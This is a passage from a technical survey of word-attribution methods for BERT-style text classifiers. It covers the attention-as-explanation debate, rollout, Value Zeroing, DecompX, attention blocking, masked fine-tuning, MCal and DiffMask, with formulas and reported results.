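Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly and separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the weights have to reproduce only one number, the prediction, so it is not surprising that other weights can do it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

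They therefore trained complete networks as adversaries. Each adversary $a$ learned to match the predictions of an ordinary network $b$ while moving its attention as far away as possible, by minimizing

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

With two labels, TVD is just the difference in probability. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the adversary gains by changing its attention.

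On four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial models whose attention diverged from the original models' by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. Their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036, and they classified about as well as the originals. Still, attention was harder to change than the text-by-text search had suggested, except on SST, where it could be changed almost freely.

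Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether attention weights mark useful words. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and fixed its attention weights in advance. The table gives F1 scores, with the ordinary recurrent network for comparison:

| Dataset | Recurrent network, own weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, recurrent network's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
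|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The ordinary network's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and they helped more than weights the simple network learned itself, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversaries' weights worked much worse on three of the four datasets. (On Diabetes, the adversary was also a weaker classifier, with an F1 of 0.690.) As the second column shows, equal weights lowered the recurrent network's score on SST by less than a point, so attention contributes little there. Weights that a network doesn't need can't explain much, so Wiegreffe and Pinter left out two news datasets where attention also contributed little.

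The adversaries' poor guidance can support either side. On SST and IMDB, the adversaries classified about as well as the original networks while giving high attention to words that are little use on their own, probably because the vectors at those words held information from elsewhere in the text. Anyone who read such an adversary's attention as an explanation would be misled and could not tell this from the weights. Ordinary training seems to produce fairly sensible attention, but nothing in the design guarantees it. Wiegreffe and Pinter come close to saying this when they write that their results should concern anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention, though attention can still supply a plausible one.

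How much this kind of adversarial training can change attention may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it failed to produce different attention for question answering and natural language inference.

### Attention in BERT

Neither side of the 2019 dispute tested BERT, whose many heads and layers make the path from an attention weight to the prediction longer.

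Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, measured how well attention from [CLS] identifies the words that matter to fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They averaged it over all heads and layers. They also tried a version that takes into account how the label's score responds to each weight. If $A^{\ell h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $G^{\ell h}$ the gradients of the label's score with respect to those weights, then

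$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} A^{\ell h} \circ \max(G^{\ell h}, 0),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads. A word's score is its entry in the row for [CLS]. A large weight that doesn't affect the label gets a score near zero. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better), with [MASK] in place of the removed words:

| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
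|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same, weighted by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone is clearly better than chance but clearly worse than the other two methods. Gradient-weighted attention is about as good as SHAP overall and needs only one forward and one backward pass. Eggen and colleagues think attention is worth including in an explanation, but say the weights alone aren't faithful attributions.

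*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared attention with the words that people marked as important. On SST-2, attention in BERT's last layer had an F1 score of 0.327, against 0.258 for random marks and 0.347 for LIME. Mihaila then trained a small network to predict the human marks from 24 attention weights per token, which were each head's attention from [CLS] to the token and back. This network scored 0.398 on SST-2, although it was trained only on two other tasks. These results suggest that attention contains information about which words people find important, but they don't show that those words decide BERT's prediction.

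This recent work uses attention weights as one input to other scores. Other researchers have tried to correct the weights themselves by accounting for more of what happens inside BERT.

### Rollout and the size of the vectors

Reading attention in the last layer assumes that the vector at each position still stands for the word that was originally there. Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, drops this assumption by following the weights back through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix $A^{\ell}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

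$$\tilde{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{L}\cdots\tilde{A}^{2}\tilde{A}^{1}.$$

In the first layer of an invented two-layer network, "film" puts 0.9 of its attention on "dull" and 0.1 on itself, while [CLS] attends only to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] puts 0.8 on "film" and 0.2 on itself. The last layer alone gives "film" a score of 0.8 and "dull" a score of zero. Rollout gives "film" $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$ and "dull" $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$, because some of what [CLS] receives from "film" came from "dull".

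The two halves in the formula assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. Any errors in the weights rollout multiplies also carry over into its results. In Mihaila's comparison on SST-2, rollout agreed with people less than random marks did (0.133 against 0.258), although on hate speech it did about as well as last-layer attention.

An attention weight also says nothing about the size of the vector that it multiplies. Kobayashi and colleagues dropped the assumption that all these vectors are equally large in *Attention is not only a weight* (2020). They measure the length of what position $j$ actually sends to position $i$,

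$$\Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O \Big\rVert,$$

where $v^h_j$ is the value vector in head $h$ and $W^h_O$ is the matrix that combines the heads. With one head, a weight of 0.9 on a comma whose transformed value vector has length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on "dull" with a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3. Something like this does happen in BERT. For frequent tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors.

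Their follow-up from 2021, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, dropped the assumption that attention can be studied apart from the residual connection and normalization around it. Normalization looks hard to divide among words because it rescales the whole sum. But once its scaling factor is known from the actual run, it can be applied to each part separately. If $z = \sum_k z_k$ is the vector before normalization, then

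$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \sum_k \frac{z_k - m(z_k)}{s(z)} \odot \gamma \;+\; \beta,$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. This measures the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer, where rollout simply assumes an even split.

By this measure, the residual connection and normalization largely cancel the mixing, and BERT mostly preserves the vector at each position. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) object that the residual connection carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with those at other positions. The vector at "film" can pass through layer eight almost unchanged and still hold much information about "dull".

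Two methods from 2022 combined these ideas with rollout. GlobEnc also includes the second residual connection and normalization in each layer. ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, measures each contribution by its distance from the combined output instead of its length, which turned out to be unreliable. Both leave out the feed-forward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters. That network can't move information between words, but it can amplify or suppress what a position has received.

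### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues drop the assumption that the feed-forward network can be ignored. Their method, Value Zeroing, tests the whole layer at once. To measure how much position $i$ draws on word $j$ in a given layer:

1. Run the layer normally and keep its output at position $i$, $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Replace the value vector of word $j$ with zeros in every head. Leave all queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay exactly as they were.
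3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, normalization and feed-forward network, and keep the new output, $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs as the score:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\, \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big).$$

Erasing the word's whole vector at the start of the layer would also change its query and key, which would change how the other words' attention is distributed. The score would then mix the loss of the word's content with the effect of the new attention pattern. Value Zeroing sets only the word's value vector to zero, so a head that gave "pictures" a weight of 0.4 still gives it 0.4, but the word adds nothing to the head's output.

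To test the method, Mohebbi and colleagues needed sentences in which one word is known to matter. They took 4,276 examples from five sets of grammatical agreement tasks in BLiMP and used half for training and half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT must choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines that the answer is plural. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must have used that word. A good score should therefore show that the masked position draws on it.

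Raw attention identified the decisive word less well than random scores did. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors helped considerably, but adding the residual connection and normalization made the results worse again and suggested that BERT hardly used the word. Value Zeroing gave the decisive word the largest share of any method that measures mixing between positions, and this result also held for RoBERTa and another encoder, ELECTRA.

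The test shows that raw attention can miss a word BERT relies on, but it doesn't establish how much BERT should draw on that word in each layer. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore also measured how easily a simple classifier could tell singular from plural using the vector at the masked position. This tended to be easier in layers where Value Zeroing gave the decisive word a higher score, with a rank correlation of 0.65 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 for raw attention. These correlations are based on only 12 layers.

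To score the whole network, Mohebbi and colleagues combined the scores from each layer with rollout and compared the results with leave-one-out. In the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation with leave-one-out was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI, 0.14 for the size-weighted scores and −0.07 for raw attention. Even the highest of these is low. Leave-one-out also handles redundant words poorly, which weakens the comparison, but this matters less in sentences with a single decisive word than it would in film reviews.

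### Dividing each vector among the words

Rollout reduces each exchange between two positions to one number, and so loses the direction of the vector that passed between them. This matters because a later layer may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, drop the assumption that one number is enough. They divide every vector in the network into one part per input token,

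$$x^{\ell}_i = \sum_k x^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k},$$

where $x^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. The procedure goes like this:

1. At the input, assign each vector entirely to its own token.
2. In each attention head, combine the parts with the attention weights from the actual run. The part for "dull" at [CLS] is the weighted sum of the parts for "dull" at all positions.
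3. Pass every part through the residual connections, normalization and feed-forward network.
4. Repeat for all layers, then pass the parts of the [CLS] vector through the output layer.

The result is one number per token and label. For each label $c$, the numbers add up to the score that the classifier computes before the softmax:

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \Leftarrow k}.$$

A positive number means that a word supports the label, and a negative number means that it counts against it. The methods based on rollout can't make this distinction, because they stop before the output layer. In one sentence pair that the classifier labelled as entailment, they highlighted the words "or bolted", which mattered for the label contradiction instead.

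Two steps of the calculation have no exact division. One is adding a bias, a learned vector that belongs to no word. DecompX divides each bias $b$ among the parts $z_k$ in proportion to how strongly they align with it, in either direction:

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_l |b \cdot z_l|}.$$

If the dot products for two tokens are 3 and −1, the first gets 75% of the bias and the second 25%.

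The other is the activation function in the feed-forward network, which is nonlinear, so its output for a sum isn't the sum of its outputs for the parts. For a total input $x$ and output $f(x)$, DecompX replaces the function with the straight line through the origin and $(x, f(x))$, which multiplies every part by $f(x)/x$. The parts then add up to the right output, but they can hide a word's effect. Suppose "great" contributes 4 to an input and "not" contributes −7. The total is −3, for which BERT's activation function returns about −0.004, and both parts shrink to less than 0.01 in size. Without "not", the output would have been about 4, so "not" had a large effect by cancelling "great" but gets almost no credit for it at this step.

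DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so its scores leave out any influence a word has on the prediction by changing the attention weights of other words.

### How well DecompX does

Modarressi and colleagues tested the scores with deletion curves, masking the tokens instead of deleting them. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT classifiers (lower is better), followed by the average drop in the probability of the predicted label (higher is better):

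| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI (questions and answers) | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.1 / 0.307 | 48.1 / 0.498 | 64.9 / 0.342 | 47.7 / 0.401 |
| ALTI | 57.7 / 0.416 | 45.9 / 0.515 | 63.9 / 0.355 | 43.3 / 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.5 / 0.340 | 40.8 / 0.579 | 61.1 / 0.381 | 45.2 / 0.445 |
| DecompX | 40.8 / 0.627 | 32.6 / 0.703 | 57.5 / 0.453 | 38.7 / 0.612 |

DecompX outperforms the other methods in every comparison, by a wide margin on SST-2. It also finds small sets of words that are enough to predict the right label. When the model saw only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX and by 7.3 points with the next-best method.

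Part of DecompX's lead probably comes from the signs of its scores. Masking a word that counts against the predicted label tends to raise that label's probability, so a ranking does better on this test if it puts such words last. GlobEnc and ALTI produce no signs, and Modarressi and colleagues used the length of the gradient vector for the gradient-based scores, which removes their signs. When they removed the output layer from DecompX, which also removed the signs, the drop on SST-2 shrank from 0.627 to 0.288, below both GlobEnc and ALTI. On MNLI it shrank only to 0.591, still ahead of the other methods. A comparison with signed gradient scores would have been fairer.

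Leaving out the feed-forward network reduced the drop on SST-2 to 0.494, so including it was worthwhile. Leaving out the biases hardly changed the drop (0.635), which suggests that the rough rule for dividing them does little harm to the ranking, although the rule does affect the size and sign of individual scores.

Modarressi and colleagues also tested Value Zeroing with rollout on RoBERTa, where it did poorly on SST-2 and MNLI. They attribute the gap between these results and the method's original ones to the original evaluation, which compared it with leave-one-out and therefore rewarded low scores for redundant words. They concede that the different tasks may explain some of the gap.

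DecompX can credit both words when two are redundant, because it measures what each one contributed in the actual run. It doesn't predict what the classifier would do if either were deleted. If "great" contributes 2 to the score for a positive review, deleting it won't generally lower the score by 2, because the deletion may change every later vector.

### Blocking attention to a word

A researcher who wants to know what happens without a word can forbid the other positions to attend to it. If $s_{ij}$ is the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, blocking word $w$ changes the attention weights to

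$$\alpha'_{iw} = 0, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \neq w}\exp(s_{il})} \quad \text{for } j \neq w.$$

Unlike Value Zeroing, this redistributes the word's weight. If "dull" had 0.4 of the attention and "film" 0.3, "film" now gets $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.

Blocking attention to a word in only one layer removes little of its influence. By layer nine, for example, other positions already contain information about the word, which is still available to [CLS] through them. Blocking layer one also fails, because the word's own vector is still available in layer two.

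Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced how this kind of information moves through BERT. They studied how a masked verb receives the number of its subject, as in "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", where BERT should prefer "goes" to "go". They trained a linear classifier to read singular or plural from BERT's vectors. If $\theta$ is the direction that this classifier uses, they removed it from each vector $r$ by computing

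$$r' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) r,$$

and repeated the process with new classifiers until none could read the number. Then they checked whether BERT still chose the right verb. Removing the number harmed its choices, so BERT had been using that information.

Information about the subject's grammatical number passed from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. Most of it could therefore still reach the verb if a researcher blocked only the verb's attention to its subject, even in every layer. Similarly, if a researcher blocked only the attention from [CLS] to "dull" in a sentiment classifier, most of the information about "dull" could probably still reach [CLS] through other tokens.

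To remove the word completely, the block has to cover all layers and all other positions. No other vector then ever receives anything from the word, and its contribution is

$$a_w = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } w \text{ blocked}).$$

Blocking a word keeps later words in their positions, unlike deletion, and gives the classifier no mask token to fill in, unlike masking. The input is still slightly unusual because it has an empty place in the middle of the text, while blocked positions in training are normally only padding at the end. The damage seems small, since blocking was one of the two least disruptive methods in the removal tests by Hase and colleagues.

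Redundancy remains a problem, as it is for deletion and replacement. Blocking "fresh" in "a breath of fresh air" leaves no mask for the model to fill in, but a classifier may have learned that "a breath of" and "air" tend to appear together in praise.

### An example from Chinese

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From BERT to LLMs*, used blocking to study how BERT chooses Chinese measure words. A measure word stands between a number and a noun, a little like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper", and the noun largely determines which one is right. Linguists call these words "classifiers", a term unrelated to networks that classify texts.

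The researchers sampled 11,917 sentences, hid the measure word behind a mask token and had BERT rank 172 candidates. Then they blocked attention to different parts of the sentence by setting entries in BERT's attention mask to zero. In standard implementations of BERT, this blocks a token in every layer. The average rank in the table counts as 4 whenever the right word is not among the top three:

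| Blocked words | Accuracy | Average rank of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 1.83 |
| Everything after the noun | 60.9% | 1.89 |
| Everything before the measure word | 58.4% | 1.93 |
| The noun | 33.2% | 2.67 |
| The noun and everything after it | 25.6% | 2.94 |

Blocking the noun lowers accuracy by 29 points, far more than blocking all the words before the measure word. A Chinese speaker would expect this, and it supports blocking as a way to find the words that matter. The mask token here marks the word to predict, whereas a text classifier has no such position and predicts from [CLS]. The figures are also averages over many sentences, so they don't give the noun's contribution in any particular one.

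In the last two rows, blocking the words after the noun causes a drop of only 1.4 points when the noun is visible, but 7.6 points when the noun is blocked too. Those words must contain some of the same evidence as the noun, and BERT relies on them more when the noun is missing. The noun's contribution therefore depends on what else is visible, rising from 29 points to 35 when the later words are blocked.

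## Can masking be made a fair test?

The mask token distorts word scores partly because it doesn't appear in the labelled texts used to train the classifier. The obvious remedy is to mask words in those texts. If a classifier has been trained on thousands of labelled texts with masked words, a change in its prediction after masking is more likely to reflect the missing word than the unfamiliarity of the token.

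### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues call their version of this Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They wanted the scores to depend more on what the classifier learns from data and less on chance. In the earlier example of a classifier for single words, a word rated 0.95 scored 0.25 or 0.65, depending on the probability that a lone [MASK] got. If training includes the lone [MASK], with a positive label half the time, the classifier should learn in every run to give it a probability near 0.5, and the word would then score about 0.45 each time.

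Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On SNLI texts with tokens removed, BERT was up to 22.9 points more accurate than after ordinary training. The method of removal also no longer mattered much. The only clear gap left was 2.23 points between blocked attention and zero vectors, with 80% of the tokens removed. The dispute over what should replace removed tokens therefore mainly concerns classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

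But these copies are missing at least half their tokens, while leave-one-out removes only one word, so a text with one gap is still unlike anything in the training data.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range with a procedure they call masked fine-tuning:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts and leave every second one whole.
2. For each of the others, draw a masking rate $r$ between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely.
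3. Replace each token of that text with [MASK] with probability $r$, and keep the label.
4. Train on the whole batch at once.
5. After each pass through the data, check the classifier on two copies of the validation texts, one whole and one masked in the same way. At the end, keep the version that did best.

For a text of $n$ tokens, this makes every number of masks $k$ from 0 to $n$ equally likely:

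$$P(k) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}\, dr = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

One in 21 of the masked 20-token sentences therefore has exactly one mask, or one in 42 if the whole sentences are counted too. For a 200-token review, the second figure is about one in 400. Single masks are rare in long texts, but training the classifier on texts with two or three masks probably has much the same effect.

Madsen and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five training runs each, and found no loss of performance on whole texts. Training needed more passes through the data, in some cases about twice as many. It was also unstable on two sets of artificial stories, where up to three of the five runs failed with the larger RoBERTa. The average over all datasets leaves out the failed runs. Half of each batch had to be kept whole, because when they masked every text, performance on whole texts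 fell and training often failed.

They also tested the classifiers on texts with every token masked. Such a text contains no information except its length, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always picks the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning roughly matched it.

### Do masked texts look familiar to the classifier?

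Full masking is the only case with an obvious right answer. For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for images. It looks for unusual values inside the network:

1. Mask the validation texts at random rates, as in training, and run the classifier on them.
2. For each number in each layer's vectors, record the largest value over all positions in each text. This gives the usual range for that number.
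3. Do the same for a test text and work out how unusual each value is. If only 1% of the validation texts have a higher value, the p-value is 0.01.
4. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, and then across all test texts.

Combining them carefully is important because, among thousands of numbers, some will be extreme by chance. Within a layer, the test sorts the $N$ p-values from the smallest, $q_1$, to the largest, and takes

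$$\min_i \; q_i \frac{N}{i}.$$

For 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, this gives the smallest of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.30, which is 0.03. A final value below 0.05 counts as evidence that at least some of the texts are out of distribution.

Attribution tests don't mask at random, so Madsen and colleagues masked the test texts in the order that each attribution method gave. The texts passed in almost all cases after masked fine-tuning but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, apparently passed even after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because its 7,542 training examples are too few to erase what the network had learned about the mask token. A few datasets failed at 100% masking even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues blame the test, which has little to compare with because very few validation texts are fully masked.

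The test can reject the hypothesis that a text is in distribution, but passing doesn't confirm it. The test also compares masked texts with other masked texts. A classifier that fills in "fresh" whenever it receives "a breath of [MASK] air" would pass easily, so the test doesn't measure whether a classifier recovers the masked word.

### Which scores did best

Madsen and colleagues then evaluated attribution methods on these classifiers as in recursive ROAR, masking 10% of the tokens at a time, but without retraining. The table shows the area between the performance curves for random masking and for each method, which is the average gap between them in percentage points. Higher is better. Signed scores put words that support the label first and words against it last, while absolute scores ignore the direction. The figures are for the smaller RoBERTa:

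| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | BoolQ | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 24.4 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 17.0 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 46.1 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 52.0 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 21.2 | 50.6 |

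(CoLA uses a correlation measure instead of accuracy.)

Much of signed leave-one-out's lead comes from the signs. On SST-2, a method that reduced the classifier to guessing from the first step would get an area of about 30. Signed scores can exceed this because masking the supporting words and keeping the opposing ones pushes the classifier to the wrong label. Among absolute scores on SST-2, leave-one-out is only slightly ahead of integrated gradients, at 16.6 against 13.7.

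Beam search, which Madsen and colleagues take from earlier work, looks directly for the masking order that lowers the prediction fastest. It masks each token in turn and keeps the ten choices that lower the prediction most. It then tries every possible second token with each of those, keeps the best ten again, and continues until every token is masked. This helps when words are redundant. In "The film is dull and lifeless", once one adjective is masked, masking the other has by far the largest effect, so both tend to come early in the order. Which comes first means little, and the order doesn't measure how much either contributed.

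The search needs up to about 1,900 runs of the classifier for a 20-token sentence, and about 160,000 for a 179-token review. Madsen and colleagues didn't attempt it on the datasets with the longest texts. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best order, so leave-one-out can beat it, as it does on BoolQ.

There is some reason to doubt the wins for leave-one-out and beam search. Both methods compute their scores by masking, and the test also uses masking, so it probably favours them in the way Pham and colleagues found for deletion and replacement. Masked fine-tuning makes the masked texts less strange but doesn't remove this advantage.

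### A different classifier

Masked fine-tuning can't explain a classifier that already exists. Someone who wants to know why an ordinary hate-speech classifier flagged a post would have to train a new one, and the new scores would describe the new classifier, which might rely on different words even if it gave the same label. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using the masked version from the start. That is reasonable for anyone still building a classifier, since accuracy doesn't suffer. It also avoids ROAR's main weakness, because the classifier being tested is the one people use.

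It is harder to say whether masked fine-tuning makes word scores more faithful. Madsen and colleagues believe it does, but they couldn't measure faithfulness with and without it, because their measure relies on masking and they consider it invalid for a classifier that wasn't fine-tuned with masking. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the older recursive ROAR results. Absolute integrated gradients rose from 32.9% to 45.3% of the largest possible area on SST-2, and from −27.9%, which is worse than chance, to 100.9% on one set of artificial stories. But the two tests use different classifiers, and recursive ROAR leaks the label, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better explanations.

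A test that doesn't involve masking could settle more of this. One could plant a shortcut token in the training texts, train one classifier normally and another with masks, and count how often leave-one-out ranks the planted token first for each classifier. Like other tests with planted tokens, this one would not measure recovery.

### Does practice with masks improve guessing?

Masked training might even make recovery worse. During training, the classifier has to give the right label to texts with words missing, and guessing what the missing words said is a good way to do that. If the masks fall at random, the output that minimizes the training loss for a text with word $i$ masked is the probability of the label given the remaining words:

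$$P(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{-i})\, P(y \mid x_{-i}, w).$$

This is the average over likely replacements that input marginalization estimates with hundreds of runs. An ideally trained classifier would compute it in a single run, but leave-one-out would then understate the contribution of predictable words, as input marginalization does. Suppose that "fresh" fills the gap in "a breath of [MASK] air" 98% of the time, and that the review has a 0.97 probability of being positive with "fresh" and 0.60 with any other word. The best output for the masked text is $0.98 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.60 \approx 0.963$, so "fresh" scores 0.007, even though replacing it with a neutral word would lower the probability by 0.37.

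Masked training can also change how a classifier handles redundant words. An ordinary classifier might learn to rely on "dull" and give little weight to "lifeless". With masked training, it also has to label the review correctly when "dull" is missing, which rewards using "lifeless" as a backup. Leave-one-out would then give "dull" a lower score. That score would be correct for the new classifier but even less informative about which words the classifier used.

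Neither study set out to measure this, but some of the results are consistent with it. Hase and colleagues found a gain of up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts, which means that the classifier got better at using the remaining words. Comprehensiveness was lower after their training, by up to 24.16 points when a random search chose the words. They attribute this to strange inputs, which can easily push an ordinary classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 and so make it easy to find words whose removal seems to have a large effect. Better use of the remaining words would also lower comprehensiveness, and both probably contribute. Madsen and colleagues describe masked fine-tuning as a way of making a model robust to missing information.

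It is not known how close real classifiers come to the ideal output. They may not learn much from a few thousand labelled reviews about which words fit which gaps, although BERT and RoBERTa already learned this in pretraining. The substitution test can measure how close a classifier comes, and it should be more accurate after masked fine-tuning, because the classifier has then been fine-tuned on inputs containing the mask token.

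### Correcting the output instead

Many users can't retrain the classifier. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its output. MCal is meant to reduce missingness bias, the tendency of incomplete inputs to push predictions towards a particular label.

Let $z'$ be the list of scores, one per label, that the frozen model gives to an incomplete text $x'$. MCal replaces them with $Wz' + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. With two labels, this means fitting six numbers. The target is the label $c$ that the same model gave to the whole text $x$, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

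$$L(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\log \sum_k e^{(Wz'+b)_k} - (Wz'+b)_c\Big].$$

The problem is convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The model is frozen, so $z'$ is a list of fixed numbers and $Wz'+b$ is linear in $W$ and $b$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear in the unknowns and when a linear term is subtracted. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that fitting always leads to the same solution, but convexity guarantees only the same lowest loss, because adding one constant to every entry of $b$ gives a different solution with the same probabilities.

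Suppose, for example, that masking any word or punctuation mark adds 1 to the score for "negative". A review with scores of 2 for positive and −1 for negative has log-odds of 3. Masking a comma lowers the log-odds to 2, so each comma scores 1. The correction subtracts 1 from the negative score of each masked text, which returns the log-odds to 3 when a comma is masked and reduces the comma's score to 0.

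In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy. On brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations. MCal worked best with a separate correction for each share of missing input, such as 10% or 20%. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

The language tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with the string "UNKWORDS" in place of the missing words, and no test used a masked language model. The method would apply to BERT without changes, but its benefit for single-word scores is doubtful. This is because one missing word in a 30-word review is about 3% of the text, and the nearest correction in the language tests is the one for 0%, which comes from texts with nothing missing.

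Correcting the output also can't restore or remove information. If masking "fresh" and masking a comma produce the same two scores, MCal treats the two texts identically, even though the classifier recovered "fresh" from context and the comma was irrelevant to its prediction. The loss can even penalize a correct answer. When so many words of an SNLI premise are masked that "neutral" becomes the right label, MCal's target is still the label of the complete pair, so MCal would tend to treat the shift toward "neutral" as bias.

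### Hindsight bias

Even a trustworthy prediction on an incomplete text can mislead us about which words the model used. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network that decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer keeps a single 8 and discards the rest. Yet the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s. It could do without the other digits, but this became clear only after the search had removed them. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because a model may have used a word even if it gives the same answer without it.

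Searches for a sufficient set of words are the most vulnerable to this problem. Hase and colleagues developed one of the better search methods, parallel local search. It starts from ten random sets of words, makes small changes, and keeps each change that improves the result, with about 1,000 runs in total. It was the only method they tested that consistently beat choosing sets at random. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Even a very good set may leave out many words that the classifier used.

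De Cao and colleagues try to avoid hindsight with a method called DiffMask. A small extra network has to decide which words to drop by reading the classifier's hidden vectors, before anyone has tested the shortened text:

1. Run the frozen classifier on the whole text and keep the vectors from every layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen layer $\ell$, let the extra network vote to keep (1) or drop (0) each word. One vote to drop is enough, so the mask for word $i$ is $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$.
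3. Replace the input vector of each dropped word with a learned vector $b$, giving $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$.
4. Run the classifier on the result and compare its output $\hat{y}$ with the original output $y$.

Training adjusts the extra network's weights $\phi$ and the vector $b$ to drop as many words as possible while the outputs stay within a margin $m$ of each other:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_x \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \le m \text{ for every text.}$$

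Masks of exactly 0 or 1 can't be trained with gradients, so during training each word's mask is a random number between 0 and 1 that has a real chance of being exactly zero. The word's score is the probability that its mask is not zero. Exact zeros are needed because a word scaled down to a tenth still passes on information. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a similar network with soft masks for a DNA sequence classifier, and rounding the masks to 0 or 1 cut the classifier's accuracy at identifying the phylum from 95.5% to 52.6%.

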